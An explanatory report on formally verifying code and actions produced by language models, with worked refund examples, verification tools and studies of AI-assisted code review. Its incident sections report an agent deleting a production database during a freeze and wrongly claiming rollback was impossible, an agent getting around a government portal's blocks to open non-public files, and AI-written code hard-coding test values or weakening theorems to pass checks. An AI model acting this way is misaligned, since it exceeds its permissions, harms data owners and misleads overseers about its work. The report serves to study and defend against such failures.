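# Formal verification of the executable outputs of language models

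## Executable outputs and formal verification: the basics

Formal verification means proving, with machine-checked logic, that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do. A proof covers every input that the statement covers, whereas a test covers only one. Engineers developed the method for human-written software such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic protocols. Language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce much of what computers run, and researchers have begun to apply the method to their executable outputs. An executable output is anything a language model produces that a machine then carries out, such as a function, a database query, a script that reconfigures a server or an instruction to a payment system.

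In a May 2023 online talk for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the computer scientist Matt Welsh claimed that a language model is in effect a virtual machine, a computer that exists in software, and that people program it in plain English. On the talk's discussion page, ACM's *Large Language Models and the End of Programming*, a participant wrote that if the claim holds, engineers and business stakeholders share one primary concern, the formal verification of whatever those machines emit for execution. The participant asked how anyone could use existing tools, such as logic solvers and strong type systems, to establish that such a machine does exactly what people think it will do. The participant had also noticed that GPT models struggled with type systems, and wondered whether some conventional program would have to sit between the model's input and output.

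### Welsh's thesis and what became of it

Welsh, a former Harvard professor who then ran a start-up called Fixie.ai, expected people to stop writing programs altogether. His abstract for the same talk, MIT CSAIL's *Large Language Models and The End of Programming*, describes models carrying out a task directly from a description, with no conventional software to create or maintain. His slides, *Large language models and the end of programming* (Welsh, 2023), sketch a "natural language computer" that uses a database as long-term memory and external tools as peripherals. In them he dated computer science from 1959 to 2030 and conceded that nobody understands how large models work. This matters for the forum question because a proof about the model itself would require that understanding, but we can prove something about a particular output from the output alone.

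Welsh, by then head of AI systems at Palantir, maintained his position in a December 2025 interview, GOTO's *The Death of Classical Computer Science*, arguing that models are becoming general-purpose computers that solve problems without human-written code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a remark reposted by Willison (2026) that coding agents (models that write, run and correct code on their own) basically did not work before December 2025 and basically have worked since. *November Inflection* quotes Adam Tornhill, a programmer for almost forty years, who wrote his last lines by hand in late 2025. Practice has perhaps moved halfway towards Welsh's view, since some people have stopped typing programs but their agents still write code. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* adds that AI compresses the execution in the middle of the job and leaves people to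 decide what to build and to deliver it.

The forum question matters more now, and it is still open. Three years after Welsh's talk, Meyer (2026) published *Questions and answers on AI and verification*, which contains the questions left over from his own ACM talk on the subject. His listeners asked what role tests would still have, and whether a human would fix the requirements better than an agent.

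### What models produce, and who reads it

A language model can write an artefact that runs later, such as a function that issues refunds. An engineer can read the function, test it or prove something about it before any money moves. The results hold as long as the function and the environment it runs in stay the same.

The model can also choose actions while the system runs. In an example from Welsh's slides, a support ticket arrives, and the model fetches the customer's order history, checks the stock, issues a return label and drafts a reply. No finished program exists to examine beforehand, but the operator (the person or organisation that deploys the system and answers for it) can place a check between the model and its tools, so that each action has to pass before it takes effect. Meijer (2026) argues in *Return of the Theorem* for making this a general rule, which would treat agents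 as guilty until proven innocent and permit no action without formal verification that it is safe.

Plans fall between the two. The model writes a plan at run time, but the plan can be complete before its first step runs, so a checker can treat it like a short program.

| Executable output | Example | Who reads it before it runs | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Compute the refund on an order | A developer, if the team still reviews code | Gives a wrong result on every call that reaches the faulty case |
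| Database query | Revenue by region last month | An analyst, who may look only at the resulting figures | Puts a plausible wrong number into a report, with no error message |
| Administration script | Delete old log files on 200 servers | A system administrator | Destroys or exposes files on live machines, often for good |
| Policy decision | Does this customer qualify under the returns policy? | Often nobody before the customer hears the answer | Grants what the rules forbid, or refuses what they allow |
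| Tool call | Issue a return label to this address | Nobody, unless the operator requires approval | Takes effect at once: money moves, an email goes out |
| Plan | The order in which a robot visits rooms | A supervisor, sometimes | Breaks a rule through the order of steps that are harmless one by one |
| Whole program | A web shop, a compiler | Nobody from end to end | Can fail anywhere, including where two sound parts meet |

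The third column is the most worrying. In *What I believe about the future of software development*, Ball (2026) calls code review already dead and expects that people will no longer find faults in a model's code in any reasonable time. This is one practitioner's prediction, and it is probably too sweeping. Tool calls, however, are meant to run without a person reading them, because someone who had to approve every call would be doing much of the work the operator wanted to automate.

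### Specification, code, proof

Verified code has three components, as *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) lists them: a specification of the guarantees someone wants, an implementation, and a proof, in a form a machine can check, that the implementation satisfies the specification. Before all of these comes the requirement, which somebody states in ordinary language. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) writes the sequence as a chain:

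requirement → specification → code → verification

A machine can check code against a specification, but it cannot prove that the specification matches the requirement, because the requirement is written in English and a proof can only relate formulas to other formulas. The intent gap is whatever part of the requirement the specification fails to capture, and later proofs about the code cannot recover it.

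Take a requirement that any shop would recognise: never refund more than the customer paid. The function receives two amounts in whole cents, the sum the customer requests and the sum the customer paid, and returns the smaller:

r := min(request, paid)

The precondition, what must hold before the code runs, is that neither amount is negative. The postcondition, what the code guarantees afterwards, is that r lies between 0 and paid, that r does not exceed request, and that r equals one of the two amounts. The last clause looks redundant, but without it a function that always returned 0 would meet the specification and never refund anybody. (A specification that lets wrong outputs through in this way is vacuous.)

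The standard notation for such a claim dates from 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, joined a precondition P, a program Q and a result R into one formula, P {Q} R. If P is true before Q starts, R is true when Q completes. Most textbooks now put the braces around the conditions instead, and computer scientists call the whole a Hoare triple. For the refund it reads:

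{ request ≥ 0 and paid ≥ 0 }
r := min(request, paid)
{ 0 ≤ r ≤ paid, and r ≤ request, and (r = request or r = paid) }

The proof takes two cases.

1. Suppose request ≤ paid. Then r = request. The precondition gives 0 ≤ r, the supposition gives r ≤ paid, and the remaining clauses hold because r and request are the same number.
2. Suppose request > paid. Then r = paid. The precondition again gives 0 ≤ r, the supposition gives r < request, and the remaining clauses hold because r and paid are the same number.

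Any two whole numbers fall under one case or the other, so the triple holds for all of them.

Hoare's rule for assignments makes this mechanical. A condition holds after r := request if the same condition, with every r replaced by request, held before. In the first case, the substitution turns the postcondition into 0 ≤ request ≤ paid and a few clauses of the form "request = request", which leaves only arithmetic to check.

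A thousand passing tests can still miss a bug. If orders run up to 1,000 dollars, the amount paid and the amount requested can each take 100,001 values, counted in cents. That makes about ten billion pairs, and a thousand tests try one pair in ten million. Suppose the model has added a line for orders without a payment record: `if not paid: return request`. Python also treats the number 0 as "not paid", so a customer who received an item for free can claim any sum. A test that draws both amounts at random hits paid = 0 about once in 100,000 tries, so a thousand such tests all pass about 99 times in 100.

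A careful tester would catch this by trying zero by hand, but that assurance depends on someone having thought of zero. The proof exposes the error regardless, because the extra line creates an extra case, in which paid = 0 and r = request, and the clause r ≤ paid then fails for any request of 1 or more.

A passing test suite shows that no tested input triggered a bug, but it does not rule out bugs on other inputs (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026, *Verified but Vacuous*). A model agent that sees the tests can also write code to fit them. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes a C compiler, built by AI agents at Anthropic, that hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. De Moura concludes that a proof, unlike a test suite, cannot be gamed. That goes a little too far, because code can meet a weak specification without doing what was intended,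 much as it can pass weak tests. The function that always returns 0 is an example. But a proof does rule out code that meets the specification on the tested inputs and violates it on others.

The refund proof holds whether a person types the requested amount or a model chooses it during a support conversation. If the payment system accepts refunds only through this function, and takes the paid amount from the shop's own ledger, not the model, then no single call can refund more than the customer paid, even if the model requests a million dollars. A small proved function can therefore limit a system whose inner workings nobody can prove anything about. The forum participant wondered whether something conventional must stand between a model's input and its output, and a fair answer is that it must for actions that move money.

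### Three families of tools

SMT-based verifiers do most of this work automatically. An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") is a program that decides whether any values make a given formula over numbers, arrays and similar data true. Dafny, a programming language with a verifier built in, uses a solver called Z3. The programmer, or the model, writes the conditions beside the code:

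```
method Refund(request: int, paid: int) returns (r: int)
  requires request >= 0 && paid >= 0
  ensures 0 <= r <= paid && r <= request
  ensures r == request || r == paid
{
  if request <= paid { r := request; } else { r := paid; }
}
```

The verifier then uses the solver to search for values that satisfy the `requires` line, are consistent with the code, and break an `ensures` line. If none exist, the function is correct with respect to its specification. If some do, the solver can return them. For the faulty Python version, they might be request = 1 and paid = 0.

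Loops are harder to verify because the number of passes isn't known in advance. The verifier needs an invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, where q counts the subtractions and r is what is left. The invariant is x = r + y × q. Hoare's triples describe the result only if the program finishes, so when y = 0 the triple is still true even though the loop never ends. Dafny therefore requires a separate proof that the loop ends. Writing invariants and termination proofs used to require a specialist. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), a coding agent, Claude Code, drafts the specification, code, invariants and proof in a ten-step workflow and revises them using the verifier's feedback.

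Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle require more of the user and can express more. The user writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how reliable the writer is. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) sets the probability that a model obtains a valid proof of a false statement at exactly zero, because Rocq's checker would reject it. This assumes that the checker is correct. Lean (2026) lists several Lean kernels, written by different people in C++, Rust and Lean itself, that can cross-check one another.

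The old objection to formal verification was the labor it required. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) reports that verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof for every line of code. By contrast, De Moura reports that Claude, with no special training in theorem proving, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for data under one gibibyte. The result is striking, but the theorem is narrow, because compression and decompression functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. The evidence that the rewrite behaves like zlib came from zlib's ordinary test suite.

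De Moura argues that SMT-based verifiers return only pass or fail, which gives a model nothing to learn from, and that their proofs often break when the solver changes version. He created Lean, so he is not a neutral judge. A solver can also return specific values, such as request = 1, paid = 0, which are useful to a model. SMT-based verification and Lean also overlap. *SWE-Proof* (2026) supplies specifications, code and proofs for the same 500 programming tasks in three systems: Nagini, a verifier for Python; Velvet, a language for verifying step-by-step programs inside Lean; and plain Lean, where an agent writes the proofs without an SMT solver.

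Model checking can find errors that depend on the order in which steps run. Suppose the shop now keeps a running total of refunds and calls the proved function with the order's remaining balance. A customer who paid 100 dollars clicks the refund button twice, and two servers handle the clicks. Each server reads the remaining balance and then pays, so the four steps can interleave in six ways. In two of them, one server finishes before the other begins, and the customer receives 100 dollars. In the other four, both servers read the balance before either has paid, and the customer receives 200 dollars, even though every call to the function met its specification. Tests that run one request after another would cover only the two harmless orders. A model checker explores every state that a simplified description of the system can reach and reports a sequence of steps that leads to the violation.

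According to the consultancy Thoughtworks, Amazon Web Services has checked the replication and fault-tolerance designs of its DynamoDB database this way, using the specification language TLA+. The result applies only to the specification, so someone still has to show that the running code follows it. If the number of states is infinite, the check must also be limited, for example to three servers. De Moura describes Veil, a tool built on Lean that combines checking with proof. It produces a failing sequence when a property does not hold, and a full proof for any number of machines when it does.

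### What a result has to tell people

The word "verified" is of little use on its own. An engineer needs to know which property the tool proved, for which inputs, with which versions of the tools, and under what assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the rest of the trusted base (everything the proof takes for granted). If the attempt failed, the engineer wants the failing input. For the refund function, a usable result might read, "Proved for all non-negative amounts with Dafny 4.10 and Z3 4.13, assuming that the paid amount comes from the ledger. Simultaneous calls are not covered." With such a result, the engineer can let a model rewrite the function every week. Hoare pointed out in 1969 that a subroutine can always be replaced by another that satisfies the same criterion, though he had in mind human programmers, who replaced subroutines far less often.

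The business stakeholder, who may be the head of payments or a compliance officer, cannot use any of that directly. They need a statement they can agree or disagree with, such as "No single refund exceeds the balance on the order, but nobody has yet shown the same for two refunds made at the same moment." The second half matters as much as the first because it identifies the remaining risk, so the stakeholder can decide whether to pay for more checking. Thoughtworks advises firms to reserve formal methods for their most critical components. Choosing those components is a business judgement, and deciding what "correct" means often is too. De Moura observes that a specification encodes values as well as logic, and that making it formal and public at least allows others to audit it.

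Suppose the head of payments reads the sentence about refunds and objects that the shop never refunds delivery charges, which the ledger includes in the amount paid. The function is then wrong even though its proof is valid. Ball expects most future bugs to be of this kind, where the code does what somebody asked for but they asked for the wrong thing. The specification needs only a small change, but it took someone who knew the returns policy to notice.

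## Why it matters: failures of generated code and agents in production

The refund function was an invented example, but between July 2025 and June 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database, Amazon's shop stopped taking orders for almost six hours, and an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. For each failure, we can write a rule that a machine could have checked, though a proof would rarely have been the easiest way to enforce it.

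### Replit: a deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, spent 12 days experimenting with the coding agent from Replit, an online programming platform. Tom's Hardware reported that on the ninth day he discovered the agent had deleted a live company database, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes.

According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduced, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible because every version of the database was gone. He tried one anyway and recovered his data.

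Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute any of this. In a post carried by NDTV, he called the deletion "unacceptable" and something that "should never be possible", and promised Lemkin a refund. He also announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025).

The rule that the agent broke fits in one sentence:

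> While a freeze is in force, no command from the agent changes or deletes anything in the production database.

A checker could compare each command with this rule before the database runs it. It would have to recognise every command that changes data, and a filter built from a list of dangerous commands will miss any that its author forgot. A database account with read-only access avoids this problem because it cannot delete anything, whatever the agent sends. This was therefore a failure of permissions, since the freeze was an instruction in English that nothing outside the model enforced.

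In a larger company, an agent might reach production data through a forgotten chain of roles and accounts, and formal methods could still help by proving that no such chain exists. Such a proof would not have helped with the false statement about the rollback, because that statement was advice to a person and no machine executed it.

### Amazon: who or what caused the outages?

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). During outages of almost six hours, customers could not buy anything or see prices. Amazon officially blamed a faulty software update (Heise, *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*).

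The press account relies on internal documents. Rogelberg (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports a mandatory meeting about a "trend of incidents", some of which resulted from AI coding features. According to Tom's Hardware, the briefing note linked the incidents to "Gen-AI assisted changes" and listed the use of AI tools that still lacked established safeguards as one contributing factor.

Amazon rejects most of this in a public statement. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the underlying cause was that its systems let a user error spread further than it should have. It also denies Heise's report that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who work with AI.

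These accounts differ less than the headlines suggest, because an engineer acting on a model's advice could count as an "AI-assisted change". They still conflict over how many incidents AI contributed to. Amazon has the logs, but it also sells AI tools and has a reason to play down their part. A note prepared for a meeting is not a finding about causes either. Nobody outside the company can settle the matter, and Amazon did not say in its statement which outage the bad advice led to.

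The size of the loss is also uncertain. Entrepreneur's *AI Wrote Your Code. Did Anyone Actually Check It?* attributes 120,000 lost orders to a single incident in March, but it is an opinion piece that promotes AI-driven testing, and it describes the code as AI-generated, which Amazon denies.

A useful rule here would apply to any change, whether a person or a model wrote it:

> No change reaches more than 5% of the shop's servers until it has run on that 5% for an hour without raising the share of failed checkouts.

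The numbers are only examples. A release system can enforce such a rule with a counter and a clock, and a model checker could establish that no release can bypass it, even an emergency one. The rule would not have prevented the mistake, but it would probably have kept most of the store running, provided that the fault showed up within the hour. The failure was therefore in the approval and release process, which is roughly Amazon's conclusion too.

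A proof about the engineer's commands might not have helped. If the verifier's description of Amazon's systems had come from the same outdated wiki, the proof would have been valid for systems that no longer existed.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. It visited a portal where researchers look up aggregate statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the model got around the blocks and opened non-public files. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that it also wrote files to an internal server.

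OpenAI had wanted answers to research questions, but its models "took actions we did not intend", the company conceded in a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's review found that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but no patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

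The government was angrier about the delay than about the files. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after it occurred, in an email to a public mailbox. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The search for similar cases costs more than 500,000 US dollars a day and involves about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

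The obvious rule would be that the agent opens no file which the portal's owner has not published. OpenAI could not have checked this, because it had no list of what the Australian government meant to publish. It could have checked a cruder rule:

> Once a site refuses a request, the agent sends that site nothing further until a person approves.

This rule needs only a record of requests and replies. It is stricter than anyone wants, since it also stops the agent after a harmless refusal. Someone also has to define "refusal" precisely, because a refusal is easy to recognise from an error code but harder to recognise when it is an ordinary-looking page with the words "not available".

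Even so, checking each action before it took effect would have had its best chance of working in this case. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described blocks that kept returning a "no", and the first one should have triggered the rule if all of the agent's traffic passed through the checker. OpenAI controlled the agent's internet access but not the portal, an old system whose permissions failed.

### More code, less review

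The usual safeguard for code is a second engineer who reads each change before it goes live, but there is now much more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to code, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI.

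| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline of early 2025. Total volume rose to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were later 310, and the number that received no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. Human reviewers commented on more changes than before but could not keep up with the increase.

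To estimate how much of the increase AI caused, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, and subtracted the general trend among colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that adoption multiplied output by 1.46, well below the raw figure of 2.09. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so even this estimate could partly reflect other changes in how they worked. Two alternative methods gave smaller effects, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, which makes it an unusually favourable case.

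The study does not show that the code got worse. The share of changes that developers merged stayed flat, as did the share they later reversed. But developers reverse a change only when somebody has noticed a problem and traced it to that change, and the study did not directly count defects or outages.

Open-source projects give a less dramatic picture of review. In AI developers' repositories, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports human review for about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between these and pull requests with traces. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) is less reassuring, finding that most pull requests people produced together with AI closed without any explicit review.

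### Does the code get worse?

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study, compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, rose by 30% and remained higher. Code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%.

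*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, January 2026) applied much the same design to agents that submit whole pull requests, matching 518 adopting projects with 679 controls. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. Projects new to AI tools also sped up, making 36% more commits (recorded changes) on average, while projects that already used an AI editor saw almost no lasting gain in speed.

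Both studies infer adoption from traces in the repositories, so neither measures how heavily a team used the tools. In the Cursor study, most of the extra warnings came with code base growth. After adjusting for that growth, only complexity was still higher, by about 9%. In the January study, some differences between adopters and controls appeared before adoption, which weakens the claim that agents caused them. Both data sets end before the improvement in coding agents that Karpathy dated to December 2025.

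Neither study counted bugs, and code can trigger warnings or be complicated and still be correct. *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it*, a New York Times story from March 2026 carried by The Indian Express, cites a Carnegie Mellon study from January and concludes that AI tools "may generate buggy code". That may well be true, but it goes beyond what either study measured. Vendors make stronger claims. The claim in Entrepreneur that AI-generated code has up to 1.7 times as many defects as human code is not backed by any named research, and it should count as advertising until someone supplies the data.

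### Who should pay for a proof?

Investors are already funding code verification. Axiom Math, a start-up with about 20 employees that wants to verify code using Lean, raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Matt Kraning of Menlo Ventures, one of its backers, told the New York Times that the biggest problem with AI-written code is not knowing when it contains a bug.

The review figures support a version of this argument. Since a verifier can recheck rewritten code against the same specification, checking twice as many changes takes more computing time rather than more of an engineer's time. This works when the specification is shorter than the code and changes less often, which is true of the refund rule but probably not of a social media feed. Bogdan Vasilescu, who co-wrote all three studies of developers' output and code quality above, made a similar objection in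 the same article, saying that people cannot always specify what it means for code to be correct.

A stakeholder can also decline a proof because of its cost. Suppose an internal sales dashboard shows a wrong figure twice a year, and an analyst spends half a day fixing it each time. To pay for itself, a proof would have to cost less than one day of an analyst's time per year, including updates to the specification whenever the sales team wants a new column. Agents have made proofs much cheaper to write, but someone who knows the business still has to read the specification. Most software is more like the dashboard than the refund function. Its users tolerate some bugs, ordinary tests catch many of the rest, and a team can usually restore yesterday's version in minutes.

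Lemkin's experience, which the engineer Vanlightly treats as a lesson in remediation, supports this view. For a company in Lemkin's position, the sensible first steps are a read-only account and a tested backup, which both take far less work than a proof.

Rollback can restore a database, but it cannot recover the orders that Amazon's customers placed elsewhere or undo the disclosure of a file. It also depends on somebody noticing the failure. Kwon agreed at the Sydney hearing that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not emailed the agency.

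## How the requirements differ from those for conventional software

Software companies had ways of catching mistakes long before language models wrote code. Suppose a shop hires a programmer to write its refund function. The head of payments writes down the rule, the programmer implements it, and a tester who has read the rule but not the code tries to break the result. The shop then releases version 1.0, which runs unchanged until version 1.1. If something goes wrong, somebody can ask the programmer why the function behaves as it does.

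Many teams skip some of these steps, but even a sloppy process gives people several chances to notice a mistake. Most of those chances disappear when a team asks a model for the specification, the code and the tests in one prompt.

### What changes when a model is the author

Written requirements for code from a language model are shorter than those for conventional software, at a sentence or two. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person expects [1, 2, 3, 4], while another expects [1, 3, 4] because they want repeated numbers removed entirely. A programmer would know from the context which one the customer meant, or would ask. A model can ask too, but it often picks the reading that its training data makes most likely, which here is usually [1, 2, 3, 4].

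The program to be verified can also vary, because a model given the same request twice may write two different functions. Most of this variation is deliberate, since the model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution. Some is an accident of how servers process several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers, and the resulting tiny difference in rounding can change which token is chosen. *LLM-42* removes the accidental variation by replaying tokens under a fixed order of operations and rolling back where necessary. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce the rounding.

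Repeatability helps an engineer reconstruct an incident, but it doesn't make the output correct. A new model version or one changed word in the prompt can still produce a different program. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes agents as programmable systems whose programming model is "implicit, probabilistic, and only partially specified", and proposes analysing prompts, plans and tool descriptions before deployment. For an operator, a prompt edit therefore deserves the same checks as a software release.

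A reviewer can ask a language model to explain its code, as with a human author, but the model's code need not follow from its explanation. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two fairly small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Among cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security scanner, the final answer still had a more than 10% chance of failing the same scanner in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. The test used only ten prompts per model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other work, but a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

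Losing the independent tester is probably the most serious change. If a model misreads "remove duplicates" and writes the specification, the code and the tests from that reading, the proof succeeds and every test passes because all three share the same mistake. A second model helps only if it misreads the request differently, which is hard to count on when both were trained on much the same text. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a post by a researcher who works on verified compilers, adds that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Someone other than the model therefore has to compare the theorem with what the operator asked for.

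### What stays the same

The refund function still must not pay out more than the customer paid, whether a person or a language model wrote it. The proof still depends on trusting the compiler, hardware and ledger, and a person is still responsible for the result.

The available checks are also the same as for conventional software. Lahiri places runtime checks between tests and proofs. A runtime check is a line of code that evaluates the postcondition on every real call. In the refund function, it would stop any refund larger than the amount the customer paid. It adds a little time to each call and finds a fault only when a customer triggers it, but it prevents the overpayment.

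For a rule this simple, the runtime check gives the shop most of the benefit of a proof. With a proof, the shop would also know before release that no customer will ever run into the error. That assurance matters more when stopping halfway is itself harmful, as it might be for a script that has already moved half of a company's files.

### Verifying the generator

The most ambitious option is to prove that whatever produces the code always produces correct code:

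for all x: G(x) satisfies S(x)

A verified compiler is a generator G with a proof that, for every input x, the output G(x) satisfies the specification S(x) for that input. For CompCert, a C compiler, x is a C program, G(x) is the machine code, and S(x) requires the machine code to behave as the C program prescribes. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, the proof took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. It covers every C program given to the compiler, so nobody has to repeat it.

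Such proofs are getting faster to write. The post describes using Claude Code to write a 7,800-line correctness proof for one step of another verified compiler, CertiRocq, in about four days. A comparable proof written by hand had taken several months.

But reducing the labour of proof doesn't make it possible to verify a language model. Nobody can write down S(x) in advance for every English sentence, whereas the definition of C supplies it for every C program. The claim that a model is correct on every input is also false for any model that ever makes a mistake, so it can't be proved. Suresh and colleagues add that existing symbolic methods would either fail to scale to networks of this size or return bounds too loose to be useful.

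A verified code generator can still process a language model's output. In 3DGen, a system that Lahiri describes, language models translate the prose of internet standards into a small specification language. A verified compiler then turns the specification into a parser, the part of a program that reads incoming data. The system has produced parsers for 20 standard network formats. The models can mistranslate a standard, but they cannot introduce a memory error into the parser because the compiler writes it.

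### Checking each output

An operator can instead leave the generator alone and check what comes out of it:

if V accepts (x, y, π), then y satisfies S(x)

A verifier can check each output of a language model, along with any evidence that comes with it, such as a proof. Compiler engineers use one version of this, called translation validation, in which a separate program checks after each compilation that the machine code matches the source, so the compiler itself can remain unproved. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s, the sender has to supply a proof that the code is safe, and the recipient runs only a small checker. The sender may need hours to find the proof, but the recipient can usually check it quickly and needn't trust the sender.

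This approach suits language models because G does not appear in the formula. The guarantee therefore holds even if the model gives a different answer tomorrow, the vendor replaces the model, or somebody tampers with the code on its way to the user. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) raise this last risk in *Vision Paper* because most models run on a provider's servers. However, V may reject correct outputs, for instance when the solver runs out of time, and then the user gets nothing.

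Kamran and colleagues built a prototype for code completions, the suggestions that a model offers while a programmer types. The user picks a safety property from a list once, such as "no file path contains two dots in a row". The property becomes a precondition on the few functions that can access the disk, a translation the researchers did by hand. The model has to write Dafny code that provably meets the precondition. If verification fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to a total of five attempts.

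In one case study, GPT-4 had to write code that appends a file name to the folder `/home/user/documents/`. When asked for Python, it just joined the two pieces, so the file name `../../etc/passwd` would lead out of the folder to a sensitive system file. Within the study's prototype, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny version that passed on the first attempt and cost about 11 cents.

The comparison covers only one task, and it favors the prototype because the Python request did not mention safety. GPT-4 also satisfied the verifier by adding preconditions to its function that require the caller never to pass a dangerous name. This is legitimate, but if the name comes from a web form, other code still has to check it.

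A precondition can also be a way to cheat. If no input can satisfy it, the function counts as correct because it can never be validly called. The researchers guarded against this by inserting `assert false` into the function. Dafny accepts that statement only at a point the program can never reach, so a rejection suggested that some input could satisfy the precondition.

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, extend the idea from programs to answers and call the result proof-carrying output. A named authority, such as a tax office, would publish a formal rule φ. An answer y to an input x complies exactly when φ(x, y) = 1, and a proof assistant checks the proof of compliance. Before anyone acts on the answer, the user commits the question, answer, proof, time and validator version to a ledger that nobody can alter. A compliance officer would probably value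 the ledger as much as the proof, because it lets an auditor repeat the check years later.

One working example computes tax. The researchers explicitly exclude the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the specification φ, so the system can prove that a tax bill complies with the rules even if the taxpayer entered only half of their income.

### Bounding the distribution

Sometimes the question comes before any particular output exists. An operator who is choosing a model to write shell commands might want to know how often it would write a forbidden one. The aim is then a pair of numbers L and U such that

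L ≤ Pr[output satisfies C] ≤ U

where C is the constraint and the probability runs over everything the model might answer to a given prompt. Running the model a thousand times gives an estimate, but rare violations may never turn up. BEAVER, the method of Suresh and colleagues, computes bounds that hold with certainty. Its four developers were on the programme of ICLR's *VerifAI-2* (2026), a workshop at a large machine-learning conference.

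A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole response s is a product:

μ(s) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The wanted probability is the sum of μ(s) over all complete responses that satisfy C. Nobody can add up that sum directly, because with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens even a two-token answer has more than 22 billion possibilities. BEAVER therefore grows a tree of partial responses and always extends the most probable one. At every moment,

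L = total probability of the finished responses known to satisfy C
U = L + total probability of everything not yet settled

The paper works through a toy model that receives the request "Show me all files in the current directory, including hidden ones". The constraint forbids `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) and any access to the password file. After eight runs of the model, the position is as follows:

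| Response | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | Allowed |
| `ls` | 0.18 | Allowed |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | Allowed |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | Forbidden |
| Everything else | 0.33 | Not yet settled |

L = 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.58 and U = 0.58 + 0.33 = 0.91. The constraint concerns only safety, so `echo ~` counts as allowed even though it doesn't list any files.

Once a response contains `rm`, no continuation can remove it, so BEAVER can discard the whole branch at once. With this shortcut, U falls to 0.83 and the method needs three fewer runs. The researchers call a prompt risky when U is below 0.9, because the probability of a violation then certainly exceeds 10%, so the shortcut moves the toy prompt from undecided to risky.

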